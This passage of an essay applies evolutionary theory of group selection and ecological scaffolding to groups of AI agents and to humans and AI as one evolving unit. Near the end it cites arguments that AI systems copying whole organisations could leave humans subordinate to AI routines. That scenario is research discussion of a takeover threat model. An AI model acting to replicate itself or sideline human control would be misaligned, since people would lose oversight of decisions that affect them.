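| Cell fitness, over one life cycle | 3 | 4 |

In the first two rows, selection seems to favour A among cells and B among organisms. The conflict disappears in the third row, where both measures cover the same period. After ten life cycles, B's descendants would outnumber A's by about 18 to one, even though A would have seemed the likely winner after a single cell division. Bourrat concludes that a transition separates the generations of cells from those of organisms but does not separate their fitness.

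Bourrat applies the same reasoning to sex. Asexual animals multiply faster in the short run because they produce no males, while sexual species may do better over millions of years because they adapt faster when conditions change. The philosopher Samir Okasha sees two processes in this, with selection among species opposing selection among organisms, whereas Bourrat sees a single process that changes direction over time.

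If Bourrat is right, selection among groups is selection among their members, measured over the groups' life cycles, rather than a separate force. It still requires groups that complete life cycles. The success of AI agents also has to be measured across projects, because an agent that does very well within one project may leave nothing to the next.

### How groups can reproduce before they evolve the ability

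Selection among groups cannot explain how groups first came to reproduce, because it works only on groups that already reproduce. This problem doesn't arise for snowflake yeast, because its branches break off and form new groups. A more general solution is *ecological scaffolding*, in which the environment causes new groups to form from existing ones.

*Individuality Through Ecology* describes a model of this that Black, Bourrat and Rainey published in 2020. Cells live in separate patches, each with a limited supply of food. They multiply until the food runs out and then begin to die. At regular intervals, something like wind or a tide carries a few living cells to fresh patches, one to each, and patches with more living cells supply more of these founders. Because each new patch starts from a single cell, it tends to resemble the patch its founder came from. The patches therefore vary, reproduce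 and pass on their traits, even though the cells have not evolved any ability to form groups.

The timing of dispersal determines which cells win. In the simulations, a patch's population initially peaked after 16.5 units of time. When dispersal came after 10 units, fast-growing cells took over. When it came after 30, slow-growing cells evolved, because patches of fast growers had used up their food and mostly died by then. Fast growers still outcompeted slow growers whenever they shared a patch. The simulations ran for 200 rounds of dispersal, or 200 group generations.

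Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, reports a laboratory version in which researchers took the place of the tide. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which together looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to an even mix and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new ones. Green cells grew faster than red ones and took over completely when the researchers chose communities at random, but both kinds were still present after 35 rounds of choosing by colour.

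Keeping half of the communities each round is one bit of selection, so 35 bits over 70 days were enough to overcome the green cells' advantage. A few dozen group generations can therefore matter, at least when someone selects strictly for a simple trait that the groups already have. Rainey expects that more rounds would lead the red and green cells to evolve interactions that keep the mix stable, but the experiment didn't test this.

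A scaffold's effects may also end when it is removed. If the patches in the model merged into one, the groups would immediately stop reproducing. *Stability of Ecologically Scaffolded Traits During Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (2023) uses a related model and finds that group traits can outlast a temporary scaffold only if they are based on interactions between the members.

### The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem

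An AI developer could also act as a scaffold, by starting new groups of agents from successful old ones. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is a good test of whether this has happened, because the company has described how it organised the agents. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other. It asked some groups to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. One of these groups, with roughly 10,000 agents, found the answer.

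OpenAI does not report any offspring of the group that worked on Navier–Stokes. The closest thing to descent is that OpenAI put an earlier group's solution in the prompts of agents it moved to Navier–Stokes from other problems. The earlier group, nearly 100 agents, had spent about 50 hours on a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and had unexpectedly answered it.

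The Navier–Stokes groups inherited that solution from the Euler group and would have worked differently without it, but a research team inherits a result in the same way when it reads another team's paper. OpenAI doesn't say that they also inherited the Euler group's size, division of labour or methods, which they would need to resemble it as a group.

OpenAI also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each and write new prompts. The successful group received this kind of help. Sharing insights probably speeds up research, but it also makes the groups more alike, so selection between them has less variation to act on.

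The groups competed only in the sense that OpenAI moved agents towards the most promising work. This made some groups larger, but a group that grows hasn't reproduced. Rainey draws the same distinction for human societies. One society can expand and replace another, much as grey squirrels have replaced red ones in parts of the United Kingdom, but societies don't produce offspring societies the way beehives produce new hives.

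OpenAI was still training the model during the run, and it switched the agents to a better version when one became available. If the switch counts as a generation, the agents had one while their group had none. On a generous count that treats the Euler group as a parent, the groups had one too.

Lo and Zhao note that the 10,000 agents could all fail together, but the members of an individual share more than that. An animal's cells die together and also depend on the same few reproductive cells to leave descendants.

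### Copying the design of a group

The agents in a group are easier to replace than the group's *orchestration design*, which is the code and instructions that determine how many agents there are, which of them can communicate, how they divide the work and how they combine their results. A developer can copy this design and use it with new agents, or even with a different model.

Copying a design could count as reproduction. Bourrat follows the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in arguing that offspring need not contain any material from their parent, as long as the parent's form causes theirs. Retroviruses, for example, leave none of their own material in their offspring. By this standard, a new group that runs on an old group's design can be the old group's offspring even if the two share no agents.

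Running one design many times produces only a single generation. OpenAI used its system on several problems at once, and has not described selecting the system's design from earlier ones. For selection to accumulate, a developer would have to vary the design, test each version with a whole group of agents, and base the next versions on the best ones.

A developer could test and select designs for groups of agents over many generations, and it could be fairly quick. At 88 hours per test, 35 generations would take about 128 days and 300 would take three years. The computation required would be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens in solving Navier–Stokes, so 35 rounds at that scale would require about 4.5 trillion, even with only one group per round. Easier problems would require far fewer tokens per round, but they might favour designs that do poorly on hard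 ones.

This would be a breeder scenario, since the developer would choose the problems and copy the winners. The developer would also be selecting designs rather than agents. If one design won because its agents checked each other's work, the developer would copy that rule into the next group, but the agents' weights would stay the same.

### Unity without selection among groups

AI groups may not need generations of their own to work well together. OpenAI's group, for example, solved the Navier–Stokes problem with few or no earlier groups to descend from. Agents that cannot copy themselves do not need the controls on reproduction that animal cells had to evolve. If the agents also share the same weights and goal, a developer's instructions can produce much of the cooperation that had to evolve in animals.

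Some evidence suggests that groups of AI agents tend to be brittle and to cope poorly with new situations when their developers align them by hand, as Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) write in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. They also describe experiments in which the alignment emerges during learning, for example when one agent learns to set incentives for a group of selfish ones. They expect the best systems to combine the two approaches.

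The Navier–Stokes result weakens this objection, since an unsolved problem is about as new as a situation can be. The objection still partly holds, because some of the coordination came from outside the group. OpenAI's staff kept intervening, deciding which problem deserved more agents and having the groups' insights combined.

The agents also depend on their group much less than cells depend on a body. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that the parts usually become simpler during a major transition, which makes them easier to control. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have come to rely on genes in the nucleus, and some insects that live in colonies have specialised castes with smaller brains. But OpenAI's agents remained complete copies of a very capable model, and the company could move them from one problem to another during the run, whereas a liver cell could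 not take up new work in the brain.

A designed group can thus work as a unit without evolving as one. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* makes this distinction for transitions in general, which require more than cooperation or complexity. The agents could never reproduce alone, so they had no such ability to lose, and the group did not reproduce. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) argues that humans and AI could, conversely, become one evolutionary individual and still lack what it takes to be a single mind.

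Developers could still design the first step of a real transition. Bozdag and colleagues started their yeast clusters by deleting a gene and left the rest to selection. Similarly, a developer could build a group of agents that copies its own design and recruits new agents. The group's own generation count would start at zero, but the group would already have the cooperation that early groups of cells had to evolve.

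### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

The group that evolves might also include people. In 2025, Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg proposed that humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection would act on the combination (quoted in Complexity Digest's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, 2025). The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes one possible future in which humans would provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information. Rainey and Hochberg point to early signs of this dependence, including AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

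Besides influence and dependence, the combination of person and AI also has to reproduce. In 2023, Rainey had already suggested a way this could happen. A society could require everyone to carry an AI device and to copy its contents onto their children's devices. Children would then inherit both their parents' genes and an AI that their parents had shaped. If some pairings produced more children than others, selection would act on person and AI together. Parents already do a little of this when they hand down a phone with its apps and data.

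This is another example of scaffolding, with a law doing what the tide did in the earlier one. The pair would also reproduce very slowly, because it would do so only when the human had children. Nobody born since GPT-1's release is older than eight, so no child who inherited a language model's record of their parents has had time to pass it on.

Inheritance could be weak as well. Lo and Zhao estimate that AI goes through 25 to 120 generations in one human generation. At that rate, a model that a child inherited would soon be obsolete. Developers also update the same model for all their users at once, which makes different families' AIs more alike. The remaining differences would come mostly from personal data and settings, and selection could act on them only if they affected how many children people had.

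In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) distinguishes three ways humans and AI might evolve together. AI could shape human evolution without reproducing, it could form lineages of its own that enter partnerships with humans, or parents could pass it on to their children. Rainey calls the third the clearest candidate for an *autogenic transition*, in which something a lineage has made for itself becomes part of what its offspring inherit.

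Rainey places today's language models among systems that do not reproduce. On this view, retraining changes a system that persists, so the GPT line's 17 steps are stages of one system rather than generations. This is stricter than counting each training and deployment cycle as a generation, and it would put the number of AI generations so far at zero, both for groups and for their members.

The length of a human generation would not limit how often every group could reproduce. Businesses vary and compete, but Rainey notes that they do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. That could change if an AI system contained all of a company's routines, knowledge, training and ways of making decisions, and someone could copy it. Each copy could hire new people and become a business much like its parent. Since such a business would recruit people instead of waiting for them to be born,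 it could reproduce as often as someone founded a new one.

The table compares these possibilities, assuming that such a business founds another after a year and that a human generation lasts 25 years.

| Group | Time per group generation | 35 generations | 300 generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rainey's bacterial communities | 2 days | 70 days | 1.6 years |
| Designs for groups of agents, tested for 88 hours each | 88 hours | 128 days | 3 years |
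| Businesses run on a copied AI system | 1 year | 35 years | 300 years |
| Families that pass on their AI | 25 years | 875 years | 7,500 years |

Only the bacteria are known to have completed such a series. The other rows show how fast selection among groups could happen if someone set it up, or if AI systems themselves began to copy whole organisations.

People might not control the result. Rainey expects that competition between such businesses would favour employees who comply with the AI's routines and decisions. The precedent is the eukaryotic cell, in which one partner gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes. Rainey argues that having made AI would not protect humans from ending up in the mitochondrion's position, because selection acting on the whole does not depend on which part came first.
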